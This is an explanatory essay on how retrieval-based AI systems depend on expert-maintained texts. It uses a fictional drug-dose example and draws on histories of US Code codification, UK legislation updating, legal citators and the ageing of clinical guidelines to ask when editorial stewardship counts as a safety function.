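# Expert editors and the safety of AI systems that answer from maintained texts

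## How AI systems use texts that people maintain

Many AI systems answer questions from documents that people write and keep up to date, such as statutes, court judgments, clinical guidelines, reference works and company manuals. Each document is a source text, and all the texts a system may search make up its corpus. A corpus needs curation, which means choosing the texts, appraising and correcting them, dating them, marking their standing, and removing them when they are no longer valid. Curation is editorial stewardship when named experts in the subject do it continuously and are responsible for the state of the texts. Developers have also built model-side verification, in which the model checks its sources or its draft when it answers. How far those checks can replace the experts depends on where answers go wrong, which depends on how the systems work.

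### What a model has learned and what it looks up

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, gets most of its knowledge from training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this parametric knowledge and lists its limits: models make up plausible statements when a question goes beyond that knowledge, the training text rarely includes an organisation's internal documents, and it stops at some date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as that date for a model released on 1 September 2026.

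The training cutoff is less sharp than a single month suggests. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions written from pairs of older and newer editions of the same clinical guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. GPT-5, now an old model, picked the current recommendation about 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. One plausible reason, which the paper only suggests, is that training text cites long-established guidelines far more often than new ones.

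Suppose that in March 2026 a guideline committee lowers the maximum daily dose of veldoran, a fictional painkiller, from 40 mg to 20 mg and publishes a new page, but nobody removes the old page from the hospital's document store. In October a nurse asks the hospital's assistant for the maximum dose. A model that answers from training alone has been trained on years of text that gives the dose as 40 mg and at most a few months of text that gives it as 20 mg, so it may well answer 40 mg and explain why. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this failure in cancer care, where the model supports an outdated recommendation with evidence that was valid under earlier standards, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

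### From the document store to the cited answer

AI systems usually get knowledge that their model's weights lack through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds passages in a corpus and then uses them to write its answer. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe RAG as the default way to supply such knowledge. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) recommends it for manuals, project reports and case records built up over years. Old versions of documents also accumulate in these collections.

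Half of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Engineers collect the documents, which in the hospital include both veldoran pages. Software then splits each document into chunks, passages short enough to search and to hand to the model. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length with some overlap, but Tang and colleagues point out that this can break a text off mid-thought. Even if someone had printed "replaced March 2026" at the top of the old page, a cut could leave that warning in one chunk and the dose, four paragraphs further down, in another. The software then indexes the chunks. A common type of index stores an embedding for each chunk, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.

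When the nurse's question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too and retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings, and a second model may then reorder the results. In their basic form, these scores measure how closely a text resembles the question and don't account for whether it is still in force. Two sentences that differ only in having "40" or "20" will get almost the same score.

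The system then places the best chunks in the model's prompt next to the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Some systems check these citations. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes a research assistant that requires every reference to match a chunk that the search returned, which guards against invented references. This check would not help the nurse, because an answer of 40 mg that cites the old page would pass.

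*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the process into one line, where $q$ is the question, $a$ an answer, $D$ the corpus and $d$ a document in it:

$$P(a \mid q, D) = \sum_{d \in D} P(a \mid q, d)\, P_{ret}(d \mid q, D)$$

The factor $P_{ret}$ is the chance that the system retrieves a document, and $P(a \mid q, d)$ is the chance that the model gives answer $a$ with that document in view. Let each veldoran page have a retrieval chance of one half, and let the model repeat the dose on the page 98% of the time and give the other dose otherwise. The chance of the outdated answer is then $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.5$. A model that reads perfectly still gives 40 mg half the time. Take the old page out of the corpus and the figure drops to 2%. (Real systems usually put several passages in the prompt at once, so the model may have both doses in view and can prefer the later one,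 provided the dates survived the splitting.)

Newer systems let the model control more of the process. In agentic RAG, the model determines whether and where to search, what search terms to use, and when to stop. An agent that finds two different doses could search again for the date of the change, but this works only if the date is recorded somewhere it can search.

### Five places where the answer can go wrong

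Errors can enter the nurse's answer at five points. A source error is a text that is wrong, is out of date or has the wrong status mark. A status mark is a label showing a text's standing, such as in force, repealed, superseded or retracted. A model error is one the system adds even though a sound text was available.

| Fault | In the veldoran case | Can an editor prevent it? | Can a check at answer time catch it? |
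|---|---|---|---|
| The text is wrong | The new page has 200 mg, a typing error | Yes, by comparing it with the committee's decision | Only by comparing the page with something else |
| The text is out of date | The corpus holds only the 40 mg page | Yes, by loading the new page promptly | Only if the system can search beyond the corpus |
| The status mark is missing | Both pages are present and nothing marks the old one as superseded | Yes | Sometimes, if both pages come back with their dates |
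| The system retrieves the wrong passage | It returns the page on children's doses | In part, with clear titles and headings | Often |
| The model misreads the right passage | It reports the starting dose as the maximum | Hardly, though plain wording helps | Often, by comparing answer and passage |

The entries in the table depend on what each check has available to compare. The most common kind of check measures grounding, the degree to which the cited passages support the statements in an answer. An answer of "40 mg" that cites the old page is perfectly grounded, even though it is wrong. To find the error, the system must be given a second source or a reliable label.

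Giving an AI system an outdated page can be worse than giving it no page. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models either the superseded or the revised edition of pages from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. Every model scored lower with the superseded edition than with no page, while the revised edition raised scores by 15 percentage points on average.

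A missing status mark is the easiest of the five to overlook, because every component works as designed. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that approves a vendor under a risk threshold the company had already replaced. The archived policy was relevant to the query and was stored in the same index as the current one. The paper proposes a scheme in which only documents with the status "published" can reach a model. In its stricter mode, nobody may approve a version they wrote. The scheme does not protect against an approver who passes a false text, so an approved veldoran page with 200 mg would still reach the model. The newest date is not a safe substitute for a status mark, since the newest page may be a draft or another country's edition.

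How often retrieval fails depends heavily on the question. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts judged the top 16 passages that a conventional system found for each of 200 medical questions. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, a more recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did much better when choosing by title from a well-organized reference work. It could pick up to five of 354 titles, and its picks included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases, but in only 56.1% of cases that consisted of symptoms that could fit many diseases. The nurse's question is one of the easier ones because it names the drug.

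Models can misread a text even when they are given the right passage. Given exactly the right section of the right page, the same model produced plans that met the recommendation in 96.2% of cases. Strict grading of secondary details explains some of the remaining cases, but in others the model followed a striking feature of the case over an explicit numerical cutoff. This is worrying because a dose limit is a similar kind of cutoff. Kim and colleagues report a cruder error, in which GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg but had not examined the safety of doses. No editor of that study could have prevented this error, but checking the sentence against the passage might have.

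### What editors do and what models can check

The editor's work divides into six tasks:

- Select: decide which texts belong in the corpus, for instance the committee's guideline but no promotional leaflets.
- Appraise: judge whether a text is right and how good the evidence behind it is.
- Reconcile: find texts that contradict each other, such as a pharmacy table that still has 40 mg, and settle which prevails.
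- Mark status: label each text as in force, superseded and so on, with dates.
- Update: change the text when the law, the evidence or the product changes.
- Withdraw: take a text out of reach of the system, while keeping it for the record if need be.

Model-side verification comes in several kinds, which developers often combine:

- Search decisions: the model judges whether it needs outside evidence at all, as in a method called Self-RAG.
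- Passage grading: a model rates the retrieved passages and, in Corrective RAG, turns to a web search when they are poor.
- Source checks: the model compares dates, status marks and conflicting statements among its sources.
- Support checks: a model tests each statement in the answer against the passage cited for it.
- Citation checks: software rejects references to passages that the search never returned.
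- Agreement checks: the system asks the same question in several forms and treats disagreement as a warning.

These lists overlap. A source check needs a text's provenance (its recorded origin, author, version and date), which an editor usually has to supply or correct. Poor curation therefore weakens some of the checks that might replace an editor's work. Editors can also use a model to look for contradictions.

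### When editing would count as a safety function

Engineers use the term "safety function", which is stricter than calling editorial work "important for safety", a description that commits nobody to anything. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to its standard 61508 (IEC, 2004) explains the term using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard is that someone could lose a hand by lifting the cover to clean the blade. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the safety function cuts power to the motor and applies a brake that stops the blade within one second. A separate requirement, safety integrity, sets how likely the function must be to work. For protection that acts only when needed, the ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's handbook on occupational safety, uses the probability of failure on demand as the measure.

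A safety function for texts needs a named hazard, a required response and a measurable failure rate. It also needs someone with authority to act, because a document store cannot respond to a hazard automatically. Health software has a precedent for this role. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers of health IT systems must appoint a clinical safety officer to serve throughout development.

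For veldoran, the hazard is that the assistant gives a dose above the current maximum because the old page is still searchable. In response, an editor might mark the old page as superseded and the index stop returning it, both within 24 hours of a change in guidance. Each change counts as one demand, and the failure rate is the share of changes that miss the deadline. Someone other than the editor would have to measure this rate by questioning the live system. The editor must also be able to pull a page from the index without waiting for next month's meeting.

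Measuring an editorial team's failure rate takes more cases than one might expect. Bergamaschi and colleagues found 283 US topics in BMJ Best Practice with revisions between December 2025 and September 2026, of which 140 contained substantive clinical changes. A team that had to handle 140 such changes and missed seven would have a failure rate of 5%. If it missed none, its true rate could still be about 2%, since a team with that rate would miss none roughly one time in twenty.

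In the IEC guide, functional safety covers only protection that responds to an input. A sensor that switches off an overheating motor qualifies, but heat-resistant insulation does not, although it may guard against the same hazard. A single thorough clean-up of a corpus resembles the insulation. It may be the better use of effort, and the guide puts removing hazards by design first, but only ongoing stewardship that responds to each change could be a safety function. The guide also counts everything needed for the response as part of the safety function, including the critical actions of human operators. In the nurse's case, that means the editor, the status field, the job that rebuilds the index, the search filter and the model's reading of the page. Correcting the website does not protect the nurse while the index still holds last month's copy.

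People may not be able to work to such a standard across a large corpus. One pharmacist can monitor one drug guideline, but editorial work grows with the number of texts and how fast they change. Any two texts can also contradict each other, so 10,000 pages make almost 50 million pairs that might conflict. The work of checking at answer time grows with the number of questions instead. How large a corpus can a team of experts keep below a stated failure rate, and how much larger can it be if models do part of the reading?

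## The record of legal codification

Seven attorneys keep the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes arranged by subject, up to date with the laws Congress passes. They work in the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, a nonpolitical office of the House of Representatives. *An Inside Look at the United States Code* (2025), the office's January webinar, lists 17 people in all: the seven, four attorneys who draft codification bills, three support staff, two former employees on contract and one person on loan from the Government Publishing Office. Congress has been trying to get its laws into one reliable book since 1866, and has increased its editors' authority at some times and reduced it at others.

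### From a new act to an updated Code

The work has four steps, which the office calls classification, text preparation, text execution and publication. Classification starts once both houses have passed a bill. Several attorneys read the whole bill and decide which provisions belong in the Code and where. The Code takes only general and permanent law, so it includes a provision that creates a federal crime but not one that names a post office. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *About Classification of Laws to the United States Code* gives harder cases, such as a law that implements a trade agreement with Jordan, which may not be general, or an initiative due to expire after seven years, which may not be permanent. In these cases the attorneys rely heavily on how the office treated similar provisions before. Their decision does not change whether a provision is legally binding, so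 an AI system that searches only the Code can miss law that is in force, even if the editors have made no mistakes.

In text preparation, the editors divide the act into pieces, proofread each one and draft its notes. They also make small changes that the office calls translations. For example, if an act sets a deadline of one year after "the date of enactment of this act", the editors replace that phrase with the actual date, because the phrase means little to someone who reads the sentence alone in the Code. This also suits retrieval systems, which show a model single passages out of context. According to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*, the editors do not correct Congress's spelling or punctuation. They leave a misspelled word as Congress enacted it and, if necessary, add a footnote pointing out the probable error.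 A source credit after each section lists the acts that created or changed it.

Text execution is the separate step of making the changes in the Code itself. The office then publishes the result online, about 30 to 35 times in a one-year session, though *Testimony of Ralph V. Seep* (2024) reports only about 17 updates for 2023, when Seep headed the office. Each section on the website carries a date up to which it is current, normally yesterday's. If a new law affects the section and the editors have not yet worked it in, the date stops at the day before that law's enactment, and the site lists the law as a pending update. This is a good design because it reveals editing delays without anyone having to remember to post a warning. It works only once the attorneys have classified the new law, the step Seep gives the highest priority.

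Each two-year Congress enacts between 5,000 and 8,500 pages of new law. For seven attorneys, that comes to

$$\frac{5{,}000}{2 \times 7} \approx 360 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{8{,}500}{2 \times 7} \approx 610$$

pages per attorney per year, or roughly two pages per working day. That sounds leisurely, but several attorneys read every law, so each of them reads far more than this share. The figure also ignores the old sections that each new page changes.

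Seep requested $4.05 million to run the office in fiscal year 2025. Over 20 years the office has averaged a little over 6,900 pages of new law per two-year Congress, so the cost is about $1,200 per page, including the work on codification bills. Seep credits the office's punctuality to experienced staff, and the office hires retired employees part-time to keep their knowledge. A small team can evidently process a great deal of law, but Seep gives no error rate for what he calls a "high level of accuracy".

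### When the editors' text became the law

Until the 1870s, anyone who wanted to know the federal law on a subject had to search the Statutes at Large, which print acts in the order Congress passed them, and work out which provisions later acts had repealed. In 1866 Congress authorized three commissioners "learned in the law" to consolidate the statutes (Library of Congress, 2015), and they finished in 1873. Congress enacted the result as the Revised Statutes in June 1874 and repealed the acts it restated, so the editors' wording, including their mistakes, became the law.

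In an 1879 opinion for the Court of Claims, Judge Richardson wrote that Congress had already corrected several hundred errors and omissions in the revision and had left many other alterations in place. The lawyers before him had argued from the old acts, and one side treated the revision as mere evidence of what the law was. He called this "entirely erroneous" and wrote that where the new wording was clear, it governed, whether or not it reproduced the old law correctly.

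Courts still deal with one sentence from that revision, now section 1983 of title 42, which lets people sue state officials who violate their rights. The 1871 act covered only rights under the Constitution, but the revised text has "the Constitution and laws". William Baude, in *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983* (2023), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the addition of "and laws" as probably a mistake. The Supreme Court enforced the words anyway in *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), which allowed suits under the section over rights that come from federal statutes.

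The commissioners also dropped a clause from the 1871 act, which had made officials liable regardless of any state law or custom "to the contrary". Reinert (2023), in *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation*, argues that the missing words undermine qualified immunity, a doctrine under which courts dismiss many such suits. Baude replies that Congress enacted the shorter text, so courts that honour the accidental addition should presumably honour the deletion too. Jaicomo and Nelson (2026), in *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity*, deny that the deletion was an error. They say the commissioners were condensing 17 volumes into one and cut clauses of this type because lawyers of the time thought they only added emphasis. Both men work for the Institute for Justice and oppose the doctrine, so they have a stake in this reading, but the Supreme Court called the loss of a near-identical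 clause "immaterial" in 1968.

The commissioners printed a reference to the 1871 act in the margin, so the older wording was easy to find, but the reason for the cut was harder to recover. Jaicomo and Nelson had to piece it together from debates and court decisions 150 years later. An editor who trims a manual to make it easier for a model to handle runs the same risk, because words that look redundant to one reader may decide a case for another.

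Congress was more cautious with the second edition, published in 1878, and did not let its editor correct or reword anything on his own authority. Where Congress had amended a section, Richardson explains, the editor printed the repealed words in italics and the new words in ordinary type, both in brackets. Section 79 has the repealed words "no money shall be paid from the Treasury for", then the subject of the sentence, "the publication of the laws in newspapers", and then the new ending, "shall cease". Software that drops the italics when it converts the page to plain text makes the sentence unintelligible.

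Work on a new code began in 1919. The House passed bills that would again have repealed the underlying acts, but the Senate objected to the repeal, according to *Positive Law Codification*, a set of slides from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel dated January 2026. The compromise of 1926 was the United States Code, which restated the law but repealed nothing. Roy Fitzgerald, who chaired the House committee responsible, addressed a notice to its users: "Scrutinize it. Test it. It is only presumed to be the law." He asked them to report any omission or misstatement. Because the Code could not repeal anything, Congress needed a separate act, *To repeal obsolete sections of the Revised Statutes* (1933), to remove old sections that the editors had already left out.

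The same rule kept a law in force that the editors had left out by mistake. According to Wikipedia's article *United States Code*, the Code omitted section 92 of title 12 for decades, apparently because the editors thought Congress had repealed it. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that it was still valid. But during those decades, someone who relied on the Code alone, or an AI system with nothing else in its corpus, would have concluded that no such section existed.

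### Why only a quarter of the Code is law in its own right

Most of the Code is still prima facie evidence of the law. A court presumes that the text is right, but if a party shows that the act in the Statutes at Large has different wording, the act prevails. A title that Congress has enacted as a whole is legal evidence of the law. Its wording is the statute, and Congress has repealed the acts behind it, so nobody needs to look further unless they suspect a printing error. The office's web page, also called *Positive Law Codification*, gives Title 10 (armed forces) as an enacted title and Title 42 (public health and welfare) as an editorial compilation. A system that retrieves both a Code section and the original act therefore needs the title's legal status to determine which wording prevails.

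Congress has enacted 27 of the 54 titles, but these hold only about 25% of the content. (One of the 54 is an empty placeholder, so the office's 2025 slides count 53.) Congress began enacting titles in 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service's *From Slip Law to United States Code*, and has averaged about one every three years. At that rate, the remaining 26 would take until after 2100, and they are on average about three times as large as those already enacted.

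A codification bill can take an attorney a year or more to draft. The office then asks agencies, committees and outside experts whether the restatement has changed the law anywhere. Congress keeps passing new acts in the meantime, so the attorneys have to update the bill. Bills that make policy go first, and a codification bill is often reintroduced in several Congresses. The 2026 slides list "few advocates, many stakeholders" among the obstacles. The office therefore prefers areas of law that are relatively "quiet", which leaves the contested areas for last.

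This slow process gives readers a way to check the editors' work. With each bill, the office publishes a disposition table showing whether the bill restates each old section under a new number, repeals it as obsolete, or omits it without repealing it. Source credit tables trace each new section back to the old one and the acts behind it. Where a change of wording needs explaining, a revision note gives the reason. Someone who notices that a clause is missing can look up the old section, find its new number and read why the words were removed, which nobody can do for Section 1983. The tables and notes stay in the Code after enactment, and the office drafts follow-up bills to correct errors. The same method would work for texts other than statutes. For example, a hospital that merges three old dosing pages into one could keep a table of where each line went.

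### How the United Kingdom fell behind and caught up

The National Archives in London publishes British legislation on the website legislation.gov.uk, both as Parliament passed it and in revised versions that include later amendments. The revised versions fell behind. In a typical year there were at least 15,000 amendments, and in their best year the editors applied 10,000, according to a case study by the Open Data Institute. The backlog peaked at just over 160,000. John Sheridan, who ran the service, estimated that less than half of the revised legislation was up to date, and perhaps less than a third.

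Part of the trouble was the way the editors worked. An amendment may come into force long after Parliament passes it, on a date set by a separate order, and perhaps only in Scotland. An editor looked up when and where an amendment applied just before changing the text, and the next editor to meet an amendment from the same act looked it up again. Learning to do every part of the job took at least six months, so outsiders who offered to help were of little use.

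In 2012 The National Archives launched its Expert Participation Programme. Under the programme, in-house specialists research each amendment once, when it arrives, and record when and where it takes effect. People with much less training then change the text, and a qualified editor reviews their changes. Sheridan writes in infolaw's *Developments at legislation.gov.uk* that his team used to think it was maintaining a database of documents and now maintains a database of amendments, from which it can derive the documents.

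Seventy-two people from ten outside organizations took part in the programme, and in 2015–16 outsiders did 51% of the updating. The Department for Work and Pensions took part because it wanted current law for more than 70,000 staff and would otherwise have had to buy it. The Practical Law Company, a commercial publisher, did a lot of the early research because it could use the data in its own products, but it dropped out when its priorities changed after Westlaw acquired it.

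The National Archives missed its target of bringing all primary legislation up to date by the end of 2015. Its head of legislation, Matthew Bell, told infolaw in 2018 that 95.8% was up to date and that editors had applied over 70,000 amendments in the past year, up from 50,000 the year before and 30,000 the year before that. If the 30,000 figure is for 2015–16, in-house editors applied half of those, or about 15,000, which is 50% more than the old record. The new process and software therefore seem to have helped the Archives' own editors too, though outside editors accounted for more of the increase. These figures don't measure whether editors applied the amendments correctly.

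According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, as of June 2026 all acts are up to date, and so are UK, Welsh and Scottish statutory instruments (rules made under the authority of an act) from 2014 onwards. Coverage of older instruments is selective. The editors aim to apply each amendment within three months of its taking effect and usually manage it sooner. Until then, a box at the top of the page lists the changes they have not yet made. New legislation typically goes through four to eight weeks of preparatory work before its effects appear in the box, so an amendment that takes effect at once can leave a page out of date, with no warning, for a month or two.

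Software can read these warnings too. The site's page on the *Limitations* of its data service describes a field called UnappliedEffects, so an AI system could decline to quote a section until that field is empty, or at least pass the warning on. The page itself contains a source error. It still describes nearly all secondary legislation as unrevised, which contradicts the FAQs, and it has no date to show which is newer.

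Legislation is in one respect easy for editors, because every change comes as a numbered, dated document from a known source. They can therefore list the changes they have not yet made. Editors at a company whose managers change procedures by email would have no such list and, like Sheridan's team at the start, would be unable to tell how much of the collection was out of date.

### Citators and their errors

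When an American court overrules an earlier decision, the text of the old decision stays the same, and a lawyer who relies on it may lose the case. Commercial services called citators trace the later decisions that cite a case and mark its status with a coloured flag or other symbol and a phrase such as "overruled by" or "distinguished by" (the later court found that the case did not fit the facts before it). The best known are Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite from Westlaw and BCite from Bloomberg Law.

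For a 2018 study, Paul Hellyer read the opinions in 357 pairs of cases to check the services' labels. In each pair, at least one of the three services had labelled the later case as treating the earlier one negatively. All three agreed on negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15%, as Kristina Niedringhaus reports in a 2019 review for the online legal journal Jotwell. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. The services were worse at describing what the later case had done to the earlier one than at finding the later case. Hellyer's sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court had later overruled. Each service mislabelled at least one of them, one service got three wrong, and some of these mistakes led to errors in other entries.

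Hellyer's sample could not include negative treatments that all three services had missed, so the true miss rates are higher. But the rates count individual citations, and a case that five later courts have rejected needs only one correct flag to alert a lawyer. The share of bad cases left unflagged is therefore lower than the miss rates. Older comparisons advised lawyers to consult both Shepard's and KeyCite. If the two services' errors were unrelated, both would still miss about 11% of negative treatments (a third of a third). The real figure is probably higher, because an ambiguous opinion is hard for any editor to classify.

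Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, looked at whether the choice of labels matters. Shepard's uses a fixed, ranked list of phrases, while KeyCite takes its wording from the opinions themselves, and Shepard's was marginally more accurate. This slightly favours giving a corpus a few defined status marks instead of free-text remarks. Kirschenfeld also points out that outsiders can only guess how much of the labelling people do and how much software does. Hellyer's error rates therefore describe whole products and can't show whether human editors do this job better than machines. More recent industry figures help little. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* compares how much analysis each service provides, not how accurate it is.

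Citators may disagree so often because their task calls for more interpretation than codification does. An amending act usually specifies the words it replaces, so two competent editors should end up with the same text. A judgment may narrow or contradict an older case without mentioning it, so the editor who labels the case has to decide what the court meant. The figures for the Code and legislation.gov.uk measure output and delay rather than errors, so they can't be compared with Hellyer's to show whether statute books are more accurate. Codification also produces errors, as when section 92 was missing from the Code for decades before the Supreme Court settled that it was still law.

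## The record of clinical guideline maintenance

Clinical guidelines, which advise health workers on how to treat a condition, go out of date when researchers publish a trial, a regulator issues a safety warning or a drug becomes cheaper. Legislation changes through numbered documents from a known source, but nobody sends guideline editors a list of these events, so they have to search for them and decide whether the advice still holds. For 25 years, researchers have been measuring how quickly guidelines go out of date.

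### From a clinical question to a recommendation

Work on a recommendation starts with a question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. For veldoran, the fictional painkiller, the question might be whether 40 mg a day relieves chronic pain in adults better than 20 mg, and how many more falls it causes. A team then carries out a systematic review, searching the research databases, keeping every study that meets criteria set in advance, and combining the results where it can.

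Systematic reviews are slow to produce. Cochrane, an international network that specialises in them, publishes a plan for each review before carrying it out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found a median of 25.7 months between plan and review. The evidence is also months old when a review appears. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between the last search and publication in a sample of 300 reviews.

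Many guideline bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the level if the studies are prone to bias, contradict one another, cover different patients from those the guideline is for, or are too small for a precise estimate, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large. The veldoran trials might measure pain well but record only 30 falls between them, so the evidence could be rated high for pain and moderate or low for falls.

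A panel of clinicians, specialists in research methods and often patients then writes the recommendation. The panel weighs benefits against harms and considers costs and what patients value. GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation, strong or weak, separately from the certainty of the evidence. The veldoran panel could strongly recommend the lower dose despite its doubts about the falls data, because the higher dose adds very little pain relief and a fall can kill. If an AI system retrieves the dose without these ratings, the nurse can't tell how firm the advice is.

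Surveillance, the search for reasons to change the text, begins after a guideline is published. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* lists six situations that may call for an update, including new evidence, a change in how people value an outcome, and a change in what a health service can afford. It also raises the awkward question of how many of the 37 recommendations in a heart failure guideline must be invalid before the whole guideline needs updating.

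### Panels that err or disagree

A panel can follow every step and still be wrong. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* traced treatments for critically ill patients that had saved lives in a trial at one hospital. Guidelines adopted seven treatments that researchers also tested in larger trials at several hospitals, and have since dropped two. The other five remain as suggestions, although the larger trials found no effect on deaths. Some may belong in the guidelines, since a treatment can help patients without saving lives. But if any of the five is a mistake, an AI answer that repeats it would pass a check against the guideline.

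Some panel members take money from companies whose products they judge, or have built a career on the treatment in question. Common safeguards are publishing members' interests, keeping members with conflicts out of the vote and having a second group approve the text. *About living evidence*, from Australia's living evidence body, ALEC, describes a process in which a leadership group reviews the expert panels' drafts and a steering committee approves them before publication.

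Guideline bodies apply such safeguards unevenly. *A Systematic Review of Cellulitis Guidelines* scored guidelines for a common skin infection with AGREE II, a standard checklist for guideline quality. Scores for editorial independence, which covers the influence of funders and the handling of competing interests, ran from 0% to 96%. A low score can mean that a panel had conflicts of interest or just that it kept no record of its members' interests. The scores are better evidence of how common the safeguards are than of whether they work, since even a high score doesn't prove that they changed anybody's vote.

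Money also affects which guidelines exist. According to *Going into the black box*, a policy analysis of the World Health Organization, donors often ask the WHO's technical units for particular guidelines and pay for them directly, and no central process sets priorities. In maternal and perinatal health, the WHO has issued over 400 recommendations in a decade, more than it can easily keep current, and donors who pay for a new guideline do not necessarily pay for its upkeep.

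Panels at different bodies often give different advice on the same condition, even when they cite the same trials. They may agree on the facts and differ on what to do about them, so different advice doesn't prove that the experts are guessing. For example, one panel might set the veldoran limit at 20 mg because it worries most about falls, while another allows 30 mg for patients under 65. If both publish GRADE ratings, a reader can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how to weigh it. GRADE can't determine which panel is right for a given hospital, so someone there has to choose. If both guidelines stay in the corpus, each needs a label with its country and issuing body.

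### How quickly guidance goes out of date

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), a team led by Paul Shekelle checked whether 17 guidelines from a US government agency, all in circulation at the time, were still valid. The researchers surveyed 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not reach a conclusion on the last. The share still valid fell to 90% after 3.6 years and to about half after 5.8 years. The researchers advised a check every three years, and guideline programmes later adopted intervals of three to five years, largely on the basis of this one study.

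The 5.8 years come from a survival curve, which medical researchers normally use to show what share of patients is still alive at each point after treatment. Here the patients are guidelines, and death means that new evidence has made one outdated. Some are still valid when a study ends, and nobody knows how much longer they will last. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each text for as long as researchers can observe it:

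$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

$S(t)$ is the estimated share of recommendations still valid at time $t$, $d_i$ is the number that go out of date at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still valid and under observation just before $t_i$. Suppose 8 of 100 recommendations go out of date after one year, which leaves 92% valid. Another 10 then drop out of the study for unrelated reasons. If 5 of the remaining 82 go out of date a year later, the estimate becomes $0.92 \times (1 - 5/82) \approx 0.86$. The median survival time is the time at which $S(t)$ falls to 50%.

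Systematic reviews go out of date at a similar rate. Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures. They looked for signs that a review was out of date, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed in size by at least half, or news of a harm. The median time to the first sign was 5.5 years, but 15% of the reviews had one within a year of publication, and 7% were already out of date when published. Only 4% had a sign within a year of the end of the literature search. Much of the early ageing therefore happened between the search and publication, and faster publishing would have reduced it without extra searching.

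Both studies measured how whole documents age, but an AI system usually retrieves a passage, so the age of each recommendation matters more. Spanish researchers took a random sample of 113 recommendations from four national guidelines on depression, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity. Of these, 92% were still valid after one year, 86% after two, 81% after three and 78% after four. The threshold for "outdated" was low, since one study that could trigger an update was enough. Most such studies changed the quality of the evidence behind the advice, and only one recommendation, on drugs for depression, changed direction.

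If 8% of recommendations go out of date in the first year, a long guideline will probably contain at least one outdated recommendation by the end of that year. If each of the 37 recommendations in the heart failure guideline had a 92% chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would last would be $0.92^{37}$, or about 5%. At the Spanish rate, about seven would be out of date after three years. A guideline can therefore be judged valid overall while people who consult it get outdated answers to several of their questions.

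To find outdated recommendations, the Spanish team ran searches that returned 39,136 references. More than 40 people spent 1,171 hours on the project, or about 47 hours for each of the 25 outdated recommendations they found. They spent nearly half of those hours on a first screening of the references and matching them to recommendations, work that Li and colleagues expect AI to speed up.

The team first asked clinical experts which recommendations needed updating. The 17 who replied named 27% of the recommendations, close to the 22% that the full procedure later found in its sample. This suggests that a quick survey can estimate how much of a guideline is out of date, but it may not identify the right recommendations. When clinicians and a methods specialist later judged which studies were important enough to trigger an update, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.1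 to 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Why one review date does not suit every topic

Two months before the study of US guidelines appeared, Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, had pointed out that fixed review dates waste editors' effort on unneeded updates in slow-moving fields and leave advice out of date long before its review in fast-moving ones. The agency's report on the 17 guidelines, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), gives examples of both. It recommended withdrawing the guidelines on heart failure, unstable angina and depression, while those on pressure ulcers and cardiac rehabilitation still described good care.

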